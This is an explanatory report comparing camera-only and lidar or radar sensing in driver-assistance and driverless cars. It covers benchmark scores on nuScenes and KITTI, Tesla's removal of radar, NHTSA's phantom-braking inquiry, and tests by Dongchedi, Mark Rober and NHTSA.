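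Dolgov agreed with Tesla that more sensors bring more complexity and that cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance. But he argued that if a company is aiming for much better than human safety, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early", as CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes him. In one of his examples, lidar detected a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm when the camera showed almost nothing.

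In such cases the other sensors provide information the cameras lack, but where the curve for cameras flattens also depends on how often these cases occur and whether a camera-only car slows down in them. Dolgov also has a commercial interest in the question, because he runs Tesla's main competitor.

### Lidar as a simple check on a neural network

Lidar can also monitor a neural network without being part of it. A short program can check whether the lidar has measured anything solid in the car's path, without identifying it. Engineers can test such a program much more thoroughly than a network with billions of weights.

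Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a small version of a Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally drives and a safety monitor switches control to a simpler one when it detects danger. The team put the two controllers in isolated parts of one computer so that a fault or cyberattack in the neural network's part could not interfere with the safety software.

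They tested it on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long. The monitor reduced the lidar's points to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. As an obstacle came closer, the monitor first limited the robot to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the robot, the monitor issued a stop command within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. In another test, the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the robot finished the course without hitting anything.

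The results show that the mechanism works, but only at a few metres per second and without traffic. The researchers also had to shrink the side zones, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. The problem is harder on a road. A car at 30 metres per second needs to check nearly 100 metres ahead, and on a bend, a parked car or wall may be straight ahead but not in its path.

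The robot's network and the monitor both relied on lidar distances, so the check was not independent of the network's sensor. The robot used its camera only to detect a code marking the end of the corridor. If the lidar had failed to detect an obstacle, both the network and the monitor would have missed it. A lidar monitor would be more independent in a car whose main network used only cameras.

### Deliberate deception of several sensors

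An attacker can deliberately create a common cause of failure. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies, published between 2019 and 2025, of attacks on driverless cars' perception systems. Most examined one kind of sensor at a time. The few on sensor fusion covered attacks that deceived a camera and lidar together, or exploited the software that reconciles their data. Khan and colleagues also showed in a simulation that a coordinated attack could make a fused system detect an object that was not there.

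This shows that two sensors can agree and both be wrong. It is weaker evidence about the danger on real roads, because the review found little real-world testing. Deceiving two kinds of sensor consistently is also usually harder than deceiving one, and an attacker only has to fool the cameras in a camera-only car.

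## Camera and lidar accuracy on recorded driving data

Researchers can compare cameras and lidar by running perception programs on the same recorded drives and counting the errors, a test called a benchmark. One of the most widely used benchmarks is nuScenes, which the driverless-car company nuTonomy released in 2019 with camera, lidar and radar data from the same drives.

### How nuScenes works

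The recordings in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) come from two small electric cars in Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, five radars and a roof lidar with 32 laser beams. The team picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from 15 hours of driving, favouring busy junctions, construction sites and dangerous behaviour such as jaywalking. Human annotators drew 3D boxes around the road users and obstacles for every half-second of recording, and the team checked the boxes in several rounds.

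The program under test, called a detector, has to produce its own boxes from the sensor data. A box is correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of a real object of the same type. Two figures describe the result:

precision = correct boxes / all boxes reported

recall = objects found / all objects present

If ten pedestrians are present and a detector reports eight boxes, six of them correct, its precision is 75% (six of eight) and its recall is 60% (six of ten). Each box has a confidence value, and lowering the threshold for accepting boxes raises recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and nuScenes leaves out the parts where either is below 10%. It averages this area over ten types of object and four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) to get the mean average precision (mAP).

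The nuScenes detection score, or NDS, also includes how accurate the correct boxes are:

NDS = (5 × mAP + sum of (1 − error) for five kinds of error) / 10

The five errors are in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. An error above 1 counts as 1. nuScenes measures these errors only for objects that the detector placed within 2 metres of their true position. If a camera system reports a car 5 metres too far away, the mistake counts as a missed object and a false alarm but does not raise the average position error.

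*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives the test's maximum distances as 50 metres for vehicles, 40 for pedestrians and two-wheelers, and 30 for traffic cones and barriers. A car travelling at about 64 km/h can stop within 40 metres on a dry road, assuming a one-second reaction time and hard braking. The pedestrian scores are therefore relevant to city driving but not to motorways.

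### The pseudo-lidar experiment

Before nuScenes, researchers relied mainly on KITTI, an older set of recordings from Germany. In 2018 the best image-only detectors had an average precision of about 10% for cars on KITTI, while a leading lidar detector had 66%. Researchers usually blamed the gap on poor distance estimates from cameras. In *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation*, Wang, Chao and colleagues (2018) suspected that the detectors were using those estimates badly.

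Earlier detectors often stored each pixel's estimated distance as an extra image layer alongside red, green and blue. But convolution combines neighbouring pixels, so it can mix the distance of a cyclist with that of a building 50 metres behind. To demonstrate this, the researchers averaged a distance image over areas of 11 by 11 pixels. When they plotted the result from above, the cars were stretched far beyond their real proportions.

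Their solution was to convert every pixel into a point in space:

sideways position = (pixel column − centre column) × distance / focal length

The height follows in the same way from the pixel's row. The result resembles a lidar point cloud, so the researchers called it pseudo-lidar and trained existing lidar detectors on it. The distances came from a network that compared the views of two cameras.

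The most informative test ran one detector, AVOD, on the same camera-based distance estimates in two formats. Average precision for cars was 6.6% when the distances were supplied as image layers and 45.3% when they were supplied as 3D points. With real lidar, it was 73.5%. Changing the format closed more than half of the gap with lidar, so much of the cameras' apparent weakness came from how the software represented distance.

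Pseudo-lidar also helped raise the precision of single-camera detectors on KITTI from 2.9% to about 13% within a year, according to *3D Object Detection from Images for Autonomous Driving* (2022). *Rethinking Pseudo-LiDAR Representation* (2020) showed that an equivalent detector could keep its data in image form and still get the benefit, as long as the network worked with positions in space.

The results for AVOD show that distance errors still mattered. KITTI evaluates a predicted box by its overlap with the real one, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. Each cell gives average precision for two cameras, then for lidar combined with a camera image.

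| Cars | At least 50% overlap | At least 70% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, generally within 30 metres | 88.5 / 90.5 | 61.9 / 82.8 |
| Moderate | 76.4 / 89.2 | 45.3 / 73.5 |
| Hard | 61.2 / 88.2 | 39.0 / 67.1 |

Cameras were almost as good as lidar for nearby cars under the looser rule. They fell behind lidar when cars were distant or partly hidden, or when the test required a precise position. With a different detector and the 50% rule, the detection score for moderately difficult pedestrians was 27.4% with cameras and 56.5% with lidar.

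The cameras' images had only 0.4 megapixels, and the researchers thought higher resolution would help with distant objects. The system did benefit from having two cameras far enough apart to compare views, and AVOD's precision fell from 45.3% to 17.2% when distances were estimated from a single camera. The network that estimated distances from the two cameras was trained on lidar measurements, so the "camera-only" system needed lidar during development.

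*Pseudo-LiDAR++* improved detection of distant objects by 40% over the best earlier result. It trained the network that estimates distance from camera images to be more accurate at long range, and tested adding a cheap lidar that takes very few measurements. These measurements were too sparse to detect objects alone, but they could correct the cameras' distance estimates across the whole image.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

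Camera-only detectors have improved greatly since nuScenes appeared. In its 2019 competition, the top camera entry, MonoDIS, scored 30.4 mAP, while the winning lidar entry, from Megvii, scored 52.8. *CAM3DNet* (April 2026) reports 57.1 for a camera-only detector on the same test set. This is higher than the 2019 lidar winner's score, although cameras still have a larger position error.

Lidar detectors have improved as well. *BEVDilation* (2025) lists 68.7 mAP for FocalFormer3D-L, a lidar-only detector from 2023, and 73.1 for its own detector, which combines lidar and cameras. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.7 for another detector that combines the two. It gives that detector's NDS as 77.2, but this report uses 76.3, the score implied by the errors the paper lists.

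| Detector | Sensors | Date | mAP | NDS | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDIS | Cameras | 2019 | 30.4 | 38.4 | 0.74 m |
| Megvii | Lidar | 2019 | 52.8 | 63.3 | 0.30 m |
| FocalFormer3D-L | Lidar | 2023 | 68.7 | 72.6 | not listed |
| BEVDilation | Cameras and lidar | December 2025 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 0.25 m |
| MambaFusion | Cameras and lidar | February 2026 | 74.7 | 76.3 | 0.25 m |
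| CAM3DNet | Cameras | April 2026 | 57.1 | 64.1 | 0.46 m |

Adding lidar to a camera system improves detection much more than adding cameras to a lidar system. The best combination in the table scores 17.6 points higher than the camera-only detector and 6 points higher than the lidar-only one, though part of the 6-point lead probably comes from three years of software improvements. A combined system called MV2DFusion reached 77.9 mAP by merging the results of several networks, but a car's computer would struggle to do that in real time.

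Radar makes little difference to mAP on this test. *CAM3DNet* lists two detectors that combine cameras with radar, at 55.0 and 57.5 mAP, about the same as good camera-only detectors. This fits Andrej Karpathy's account that radar helped slightly at Tesla. But the nuScenes cars used an older type of radar that returned at most about ten reflections from an object 50 metres away. High-resolution radar could do better, especially in fog.

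### Differences by object and distance

Two detectors with the same average can have very different strengths. Caesar and colleagues compared MonoDIS with PointPillars, a lidar detector that scored almost the same mAP in 2019:

| Object | MonoDIS (cameras) | PointPillars (lidar) |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 47.8 | 68.4 |
| Pedestrian | 37.0 | 59.7 |
| Bicycle | 24.5 | 1.1 |
| Traffic cone | 48.7 | 30.8 |

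A bicycle is thin and reflects few laser pulses, and a cone is small but brightly coloured. MonoDIS was also trained more often on rare objects, which explains part of its lead on them. Modern systems that combine cameras and lidar are far better at both. *BEVDilation* scores 57.1 for bicycles and 90.5 for pedestrians.

The size of lidar's lead over cameras depends on how strictly a benchmark penalises distance errors. If a detector places a pedestrian half a metre too far away, its box may not overlap the person at all. KITTI's rule counts this as a miss, but the nuScenes rule counts it as correct at three of the four matching distances. Waymo's public dataset has one score that allows moderate distance errors and another that penalises them. *CAM3DNet* gets 57.6 on the first and 41.3 on the second, so it often detects an object but places it at the wrong distance.

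CAM3DNet scores 26.6 mAP on Argoverse 2, a dataset with objects up to 150 metres away, compared with 51.7 on the nuScenes validation scenes with the same image network. The longer range is only part of the reason for the lower score, because Argoverse 2 also tests more types of object.

A map can supply some of the distance information that cameras lack. *Leveraging Previous-Traversal Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) gave a camera-only detector a point cloud of the fixed surroundings, recorded on earlier drives. The detector then located objects more accurately, both within 50 metres and within 150 metres. A company could collect such maps with a few lidar-equipped cars and leave lidar out of the rest, but it would have to keep the maps up to date.

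Some of lidar's lead may have little effect on safety, since a car can usually tolerate moderate distance errors when braking. An error of 3 metres still lowers a detector's score at three of the four matching distances. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compared older camera, lidar and combined detectors on nuScenes using an error measure designed around safety. This measure penalised cameras much less than the usual ones did, and the authors concluded that apparent gains may shrink when scoring emphasises safety-critical detection.

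### More pixels and larger networks

If cameras lag behind lidar because computers extract too little from the images, a larger image network should narrow the gap. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2025) tested this by changing the size of the image network in one camera detector. On the validation scenes, the small version, Swin-Tiny, scored 43.0 mAP, and Swin-Large, which has about seven times as many weights, scored 47.3. The 2026 version extended the test to a still larger network at 1,600 by 900 pixels. NDS kept rising with network size, while mAP levelled off briefly around Swin-Large.

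These gains are real, but they require many more weights. CAM3DNet scores 11.6 points below the 2023 lidar detector. If every sevenfold increase in weights added another 4.3 points, closing that gap would take about 200 times as many weights, and nobody has shown that the gains would continue that far. Better designs and training have improved accuracy with smaller increases in weights, and they contributed much of the 27-point rise in camera scores between 2019 and 2026.

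Higher image resolution improves accuracy by a similar amount. With the same image network, CAM3DNet scores 51.7 mAP at 800 by 320 pixels and 57.1 at 1,600 by 640, and its average position error falls from 0.56 to 0.46 metres. The comparison is imperfect because the lower-resolution results come from the validation scenes and the higher-resolution results from the test scenes.

Engineers can to some extent trade image detail for a larger network. One version of CAM3DNet uses a heavier network on small images and scores 51.7. Another uses a lighter network on images with almost three times as many pixels and scores 51.2. Both versions need about the same amount of arithmetic.

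The lighter network needs about 782 billion operations for one set of six images, or 28 TOPS at Tesla's rate of 36 sets a second. Eight 5-megapixel cameras would supply about nine times as many pixels, raising the requirement to roughly 260 TOPS. If the paper counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, as many papers do, the requirement doubles to roughly 520 TOPS, slightly more than HW4's peak. To use every pixel, a Tesla network therefore has to use far fewer operations per pixel than this research design.

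### Damaged data and combined sensors

Benchmarks can also test Musk's claim that disagreement between sensors makes a car less safe. *BEVDilation* added random errors to the distances its detector estimated from camera images, and did the same to BEVFusion, an earlier system that combines camera and lidar data. With these errors, BEVFusion fell from 68.5 to 62.3 mAP on the validation scenes. TransFusion-L, a lidar-only detector from about the same time, scores 65.1 on those scenes, so BEVFusion would have been more accurate using lidar alone.

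That result supports Musk's argument in cases where camera and lidar are combined badly. BEVDilation takes positions from lidar and uses the images mainly to find where objects might be, so its score fell only from 73.0 to 70.0, still above the lidar-only detectors in the comparison.

Misalignment also lowers accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues changed the cameras' assumed direction by half a degree and their assumed position by 5 centimetres. Their detector's nuScenes detection score (NDS) fell from 73.2 to 70.8 without a correction step and from 74.8 to 73.4 with one. They also hid one sensor's data at random during training to teach the network to cope with losing a sensor.

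### When recorded tests meet a real road

In July 2026, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether a detector's score on recorded data predicts how well a car drives. They used a Volkswagen Passat with cameras and lidar, and altered the sensor data in 72 ways, including blur, glare, darkness and rain. First they measured the effect of each change on recordings. Then they applied the changes their computer could make in real time while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street.

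When driving by camera, the car used a small network that turned images directly into steering commands. It completed the route even with the strongest motion blur and failed in darkness only at the most severe of five levels. Simulated glare made it leave its path at the three highest levels, and simulated frost caused failures at all but the lowest. The rain effect took about 40 milliseconds per image and the fog effect about 288, both above the limit of 33, so the team could not test them on the road.

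The recorded tests predicted these failures only moderately well. The rank correlation between steering error on recordings and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. None of the five changes with the largest errors on recordings was among the five worst on the road.

For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. Randomly deleting points removed 26% of detections but caused no failures at any level. One kind of noise around nearby vehicles removed only 3%, but the car collided at all three levels. The researchers saw vehicles disappear and reappear between frames during real runs, which could prevent the planner from settling on a path. With lidar, simulated fog also led to a collision at every level.

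The team retrained the camera network on altered images, then tested both it and the original on drives with real mud, raindrops, sun glare and wet ground. The retrained network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed one. Some of the trouble cameras have in bad conditions therefore comes from a lack of suitable training examples, which Tesla can collect from its fleet.

The study used one car on one 450-metre street, and the camera network had trained on the same street. The camera and lidar systems also ran completely different software, so the study does not compare the sensors themselves. More accurate bounding boxes do not necessarily produce better driving. To find out whether lidar improves driving, researchers would need to train the same driving system with and without it and compare how the two versions drive.

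### What an average score hides

The labels in the nuScenes benchmark favour lidar and radar, because Caesar and colleagues labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point had hit it. If a camera system correctly detects a distant cyclist that both other sensors missed, the detection earns no credit and may count as a false alarm.

The nuScenes equipment is also old, so neither sensor's score shows what that type of sensor could achieve today. The cameras have 1.4 megapixels and their images are compressed, while HW4's front camera has more than 5 megapixels and Tesla's network uses raw readings. The lidar has 32 beams and a range of 70 metres, much less than modern units offer.

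nuScenes is also small, with only 5.5 hours of driving. If Tesla's 3.5 million HW3 cars each drove for an hour a day, they would together drive that much in less than a fifth of a second, although Tesla keeps only a small part of what its cameras record. The amount of training data can also change which method does better. When Caesar and colleagues trained detectors on about as much data as KITTI contains, the lidar detector PointPillars did about as well as a simple camera detector. With more data, PointPillars was clearly better. That result is little evidence of how the methods would compare with data from millions of cars, and Tesla publishes no scores on public benchmarks that would allow a comparison.

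Most of the recordings show dry roads in daylight. Rain appears in 19.4% of the labelled moments and night in 11.6%. If a detector with 57 mAP lost half its precision at night, its overall score would fall by only about 3 points.

Average precision also gives equal weight to every missed object of the same type, so missing a pedestrian in the car's path counts the same as missing one on the far pavement. *SToRe3D* (2026) addresses this by adding a separate score for the road users that matter for the car's plans.

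Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, propose a stricter method that predicts which undetected objects the car could hit and estimates the impact speed. It multiplies the score for that moment by 0.9 if the collision would do almost no harm, by 0.5 if it could cause serious injury and by 0 if it would probably kill someone. These weights are a matter of judgement, but the zero means that a detector can't make up for a probably fatal miss by finding many parked cars.

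The length of a miss also matters, because losing sight of a pedestrian for a tenth of a second is much less dangerous than never detecting them. Caesar and colleagues measured the longest time that three systems lost track of an object. The camera system, MonoDIS, had the shortest gaps, although its tracks broke up most often.

The nuScenes test set has about 6,000 labelled moments with an average of seven pedestrians each, or about 42,000 pedestrian boxes. A person in view for a whole 20-second scene accounts for about 40 of these boxes, so missing that person throughout would lower pedestrian recall by only a tenth of a percentage point. The whole test set lasts 50 minutes, which is too short to show whether a detector misses a serious hazard once in 100 hours or once in 10,000.

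## Tests of complete cars, with and without radar or lidar

Tesla dropped radar from the North American Model 3 and Model Y in spring 2021 but left most of each car unchanged. Testers could then compare versions of the same model with and without radar, which is the closest the public evidence comes to a before-and-after experiment.

### The 2021 cars with and without radar

According to The Drive, Tesla at first capped Autosteer at 75 miles per hour in the new cars without radar and made them keep a longer distance from the traffic ahead. Cars with radar could use Autosteer at up to 90 miles per hour. A car that reacts in one second and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 156 metres to stop from 90 miles per hour and 114 metres from 75, so the lower limit reduced how far ahead the cameras had to recognise hazards.

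Tesla also warned buyers that Smart Summon and Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance, which steers a drifting car back into its lane, might not work fully at first. Teslarati's *Tesla restores Autopilot features for pure vision Model 3 and Model Y* reported that a software update restored both. Owners told Drive Tesla Canada that the same update raised the Autosteer limit to 80 miles per hour, so on some cars the 75 limit ended in 2021, well before May 2022. Musk called the limit a precaution. According to InsideEVs, Tesla later raised it to 85, which was still below the limit for cars with radar.

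The change also cost Tesla several safety endorsements. On its website, NHTSA puts check marks beside safety features that meet its standards. For cars built from 27 April 2021, it removed the marks for four features:

- forward collision warning
- lane departure warning
- crash imminent braking, which brakes when the driver does not
- dynamic brake support, which adds force when the driver brakes too gently

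Krisher (2021) reported in *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models* that two other organisations followed. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing magazine, withdrew its "Top Pick" status from the new cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, planned to withdraw its highest award, Top Safety Pick+.

None of these decisions followed a bad test result. NHTSA said it had "no test results for Tesla's recent changes", according to ABC 17 News' *Tesla Model 3 loses key Consumer Reports rankings*. Consumer Reports acted because of NHTSA's decision and had not yet tested the new system.

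IIHS tested a camera-only Model 3 soon afterwards and gave it the same grades as the version with radar, "superior" (the highest) for avoiding other vehicles and "advanced" (the second highest) for avoiding pedestrians. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award* quotes David Aylor, who managed these tests at IIHS, as saying that performance "seems to be similar for both systems". IIHS and Consumer Reports then restored their endorsements of the Model 3. NHTSA restored the mark for lane departure warning but did not restore the other three at that point.

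Tesla then updated the software, and the camera-only Model 3 rose to "superior" for pedestrians too, as InsideEVs reported. The detailed results in IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model 3* now show the camera-only car ahead:

| Daytime test | Built before May 2021, with radar | Built after April 2021, cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle, 12 and 25 mph | Avoided | Avoided |
| Child crossing, 12 mph | Hit at about 9 mph | Avoided |
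| Child crossing, 25 mph | Hit at about 20 mph | Avoided |
| Adult crossing, 12 and 25 mph | Avoided | Avoided |
| Adult in line with the road, 25 mph | Avoided | Avoided |
| Adult in line with the road, 37 mph | Hit at about 3 mph | Avoided |

The camera-only car's improvement in the child pedestrian test came from new software, not from the removal of radar. The car already lacked radar in its earlier test, when it received only the "advanced" grade for pedestrians. Tesla might have achieved the same improvement with radar still in the car, but nobody outside the company can check that, because the camera-only cars got the new software and the older cars' result predates it.

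The tests show that a camera-only car can brake well for people and vehicles at city speeds in daylight. But they are not very demanding for a camera. Hard braking from 37 miles per hour takes about 20 metres, and at that distance an adult is more than 110 pixels tall in an HW3 image. Radar's advantages in fog and at long range would hardly matter here. Both versions avoided the other vehicle in every run, so the vehicle tests could not have shown which was better.

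### Complaints about phantom braking

These braking tests were designed to reveal missed detections, but owners were more concerned about false alarms. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into phantom braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It had received 354 complaints in nine months, or roughly one for every 1,200 of the estimated 416,000 cars covered by the inquiry (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022).

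NHTSA closed its inquiry into unexpected braking on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. The agency's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 1,182 complaints to NHTSA about a group of 695,000 cars. Adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates brought the total to about 25,900 incidents, none of which involved a crash.

Drivers typically reported that the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds while traveling at highway speed with nothing in the lane ahead. Many said this happened on sunny days with shadows across the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop or leave their lanes.

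The danger depends mostly on the driver behind. Suppose a Tesla travelling at 30 metres per second loses 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second) over two seconds, and the driver behind takes three seconds to react. In that time, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres. A driver following two seconds behind, or 60 metres, would still have plenty of room, but one following 10 metres behind would already have hit the Tesla. NHTSA judged the demonstrated hazard to be low, but noted that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

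NHTSA's inquiry found some evidence that removing radar contributed to phantom braking, because some behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data matched the switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. A link is plausible because shadows produce no radar echo, so a car that brakes only when both camera and radar detect an obstacle would ignore a shadow that the camera system misread as one. But radar also caused false alarms, and Karpathy gave braking at bridges as a main reason for dropping it. Tesla may have replaced one kind of phantom braking with another, and it has not published the rates that would show whether the total rose or fell.

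The complaints cannot supply those rates because publicity strongly affected how many owners complained. NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022. Hundreds of owners complained after The Washington Post reported on the problem early that month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* (2022). The jump reflects many owners learning that they could complain, rather than a sudden severalfold increase in braking. Electrek reported that the count had reached 758 by the time NHTSA wrote to Tesla that May. The agency noted that complaints coincided with a recall, news coverage and the opening of its own inquiry.

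Tesla also changed the software, releasing updates in February and March 2022 that were meant to reduce unexpected braking. NHTSA recorded only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Some owners may have stopped reporting the problem, but a fall this large suggests that Tesla fixed much of it without putting radar back.

The inquiry also did not compare cars with and without radar. Its 2021 cars included some that Tesla had built with radar, and the published counts do not separate these from the cars without it. A fair comparison would need the number of false alarms per million miles for each version, on similar roads, in the same months and with equally mature software.

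### The Dongchedi tests in China

In July 2025, Dongchedi, a Chinese car site owned by ByteDance, published tests of many competing cars with Level 2 driver assistance, all in the same situations. Electrek (2025) noted that earlier comparisons had not combined several brands, a real highway and other cars driving nearby, as these tests did.

Dongchedi tested 36 models in six highway scenarios, 216 runs in all. In a second series, it tested 26 cars in nine city-traffic scenarios, according to Supercar Blondie's *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations*. The scenarios included a truck at a construction site at night, a child running into the road and a wild boar on the highway. Each car attempted each scenario once and either passed or failed.

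Luo (2025), in *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*, reports an average pass rate of 35.74% in a Chinese test of advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). Fifteen models failed all six highway scenarios. In the construction-site test, 47% of the cars avoided a crash, and 58% stopped for a child.

The Tesla Model 3 and Model X had the best highway results, each passing five of six scenarios. ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) reports that no other model passed more than 80%. In the city, the Model X passed eight of nine scenarios, failing only when it clipped a reversing car, and the Model 3 passed five. A Toyota electric car built in China with the local manufacturer GAC passed seven and tied for second.

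Several cars with lidar did much worse than the Teslas. The Aito M9, which has a roof-mounted lidar and Huawei's driving software, failed three of the six highway scenarios, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025). The Xiaomi SU7 Ultra, which also has lidar, passed only one.

Lidar cannot make up for poor driving software. It can measure the distance to a parked truck very accurately, but the car still has to treat the truck as an obstacle, decide to brake in time and brake hard enough. The test does not show which of these steps went wrong in the failed runs. It therefore doesn't support Musk's claim that lidar makes cars less safe, since the same cars might have done worse without it.

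Musk shared the video and said that Tesla had achieved the top results even though regulations kept it from getting local training data. If that is true, its network worked well on roads unlike most of those it was trained on. Tesla's head of Greater China, Grace Tao, said that rankings were not the focus.

Critics said Dongchedi had not controlled the conditions well enough, and some alleged that people had interfered with cars or blocked their sensors. Dongchedi replied that it had tested all the cars under the same conditions. It also said that the results applied only to these scenarios and that it had wanted to teach the public about the limits of driver assistance, not to rank brands.

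When a car attempts each scenario only once, chance can greatly affect its score, even under identical conditions. A car with a two-thirds chance of passing each scenario will pass at least five of six about 35% of the time and three or fewer about 32% of the time. Two equally good cars could easily get the scores of the Model 3 and the Aito M9.

VISOR reports that the Tesla Model 3 failed only the wild boar scenario, while the Model X avoided the boar but failed at a lane closure. Both cars rely on Tesla's camera-based software, so a small difference in timing or position may explain why their results differed.

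The evidence that the Teslas were better than average is much stronger. Together they passed 23 of their 30 runs, or 77%. At the average success rate of 36%, they would have passed about 11 on average, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Dongchedi's tests are good evidence that Tesla's complete system was among the best on sale in China in these situations, but they provide very little evidence about the value of lidar itself.

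### Mark Rober's fog, rain and painted wall

In March 2025, the American YouTuber Mark Rober tested a Tesla Model Y and a Lexus with lidar from Luminar, a US supplier, to compare their sensors. Each car drove towards a child-sized mannequin under different conditions. The Tesla hit the mannequin in artificial fog and in a heavy spray of water. It also drove through a wall painted to look like the road continuing ahead. The lidar car stopped in all three tests.

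The Tesla was running Autopilot, not FSD, where Tesla had put most of its recent work. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the painted-wall test with FSD. A Model Y with the older HW3 computer did not recognise the wall, and he had to brake. A Cybertruck with HW4 and newer software stopped by itself.

A painted wall can fool a system that judges distance from a single image, but the illusion weakens as the car moves. At 20 metres per second, a wall 60 metres away grows in the image by about 33% per second, while real road 200 metres away would grow by only about 10%. Cameras record that difference, and a good network can learn to use it. Paul's result fits this explanation, but his two cars had different cameras, computers and software, so it does not show which of these was responsible.

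Painted walls are very rare on real roads. The fog and water tests are more relevant, but the water test doesn't show whether the lidar car detected the mannequin. Water droplets reflect laser light, so the car could have stopped for the spray itself. A run with the spray but no mannequin would distinguish between these explanations. Stopping for dense spray may be the right decision, but stopping for every shower would cause constant phantom braking.

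The Tesla's crash in fog resulted both from the limits of its cameras and from its software's failure to slow down, as a careful driver would have. Lidar may give the car more warning, but the software must still choose a safe speed.

### NHTSA's 2026 driver-assistance tests

In May 2026, NHTSA announced that the Model Y was the first car to pass its new tests of driver-assistance features. The result applies to 2026 cars built on or after 12 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. These cars passed four new tests: automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping, blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention, which stops the driver from steering into a car alongside. They also passed the four older tests whose check marks NHTSA had removed in 2021.

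The pedestrian test is the most demanding for the forward cameras. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) describes six situations. Adult mannequins walk or run across the road, stand in the car's path or walk away from the car, and a child mannequin runs out from behind an obstruction. The car's speed starts at 10 km/h and rises in steps of 10 km/h, up to 60 km/h in most situations. The car gets one attempt at each speed and fails if it touches the mannequin even once.

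There are 36 runs in daylight and 34 in darkness, the latter with no street lights and only dipped headlights. The agency gives separate credit for day and night, although it did not distinguish between them in its announcement about the Model Y. If a car passes all 36 daylight runs, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in situations like these is below about 8%. That is useful evidence for a safety feature that supports a human driver, but a robotaxi has to meet a far higher standard.

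The other new tests are run at about 72 km/h. The lane test has 50 runs, in which the car drifts towards different kinds of lane marking at different angles. The blind-spot warning test has 20 runs and the blind-spot intervention test has 12. These tests depend mainly on cameras or sensors at the sides of the car, so they reveal little about how losing a forward radar affects the car.

Darkness is the only difficult visual condition in these manoeuvres, none of which involves glare, fog or dust. NHTSA describes its braking tests as generally similar to the federal standard for automatic braking that takes effect in September 2029. That standard, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, prohibits testing in rain, when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility, or while driving towards or away from a low sun. It also requires a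 dry road and clean sensors.

These rules make tests repeatable, because fog varies from day to day. They also exclude most of the conditions in which radar might help a camera.

The tests also leave out some conditions that are difficult for radar. The standard allows no bridges or overhead signs above the test track, which were the objects that made Tesla's older radar-equipped cars brake unnecessarily. One false-alarm test does challenge radar. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes in roads, which reflects radio waves strongly, and it must not brake hard. The programme has no equivalent test for the shadows that many Tesla owners described in their phantom-braking complaints.

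The standard requires the system to detect when something blocking a sensor, such as a camera, reduces its performance, and to warn the driver. This requirement will apply to cars with any combination of sensors.

The Tesla Model Y was the first car to pass NHTSA's new tests partly because of timing. NHTSA had planned to introduce the tests for 2026 models but postponed them by a year after a request from carmakers. Tesla was the only company to go ahead voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA says the Tesla Model Y is the first car to pass* (2026). Other cars may also be able to pass. When NHTSA introduced its test for forward collision warning in 2011, about 6% of vehicles had a system that met the requirements. By 2023, 92% did.

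NHTSA can also give a car credit based on the manufacturer's own test results. Its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) says that a 2026 model will receive check marks for the new features if the manufacturer attests that the car passed the tests. NHTSA's announcement about the Model Y does not specify who ran the tests.

The programme tests features that work while a human is driving. It does not test Autopilot or FSD. When the Model Y passed, the same agency was investigating FSD over crashes in poor visibility.

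### Testing what happens when visibility is poor

Of the difficult driving conditions, darkness is the easiest to reproduce, and several organisations have tested cars in it. In *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), the American motoring association AAA found that pedestrian detection systems were ineffective at night. They also performed poorly by day, and at 20 miles per hour the cars avoided a child in only 11% of runs.

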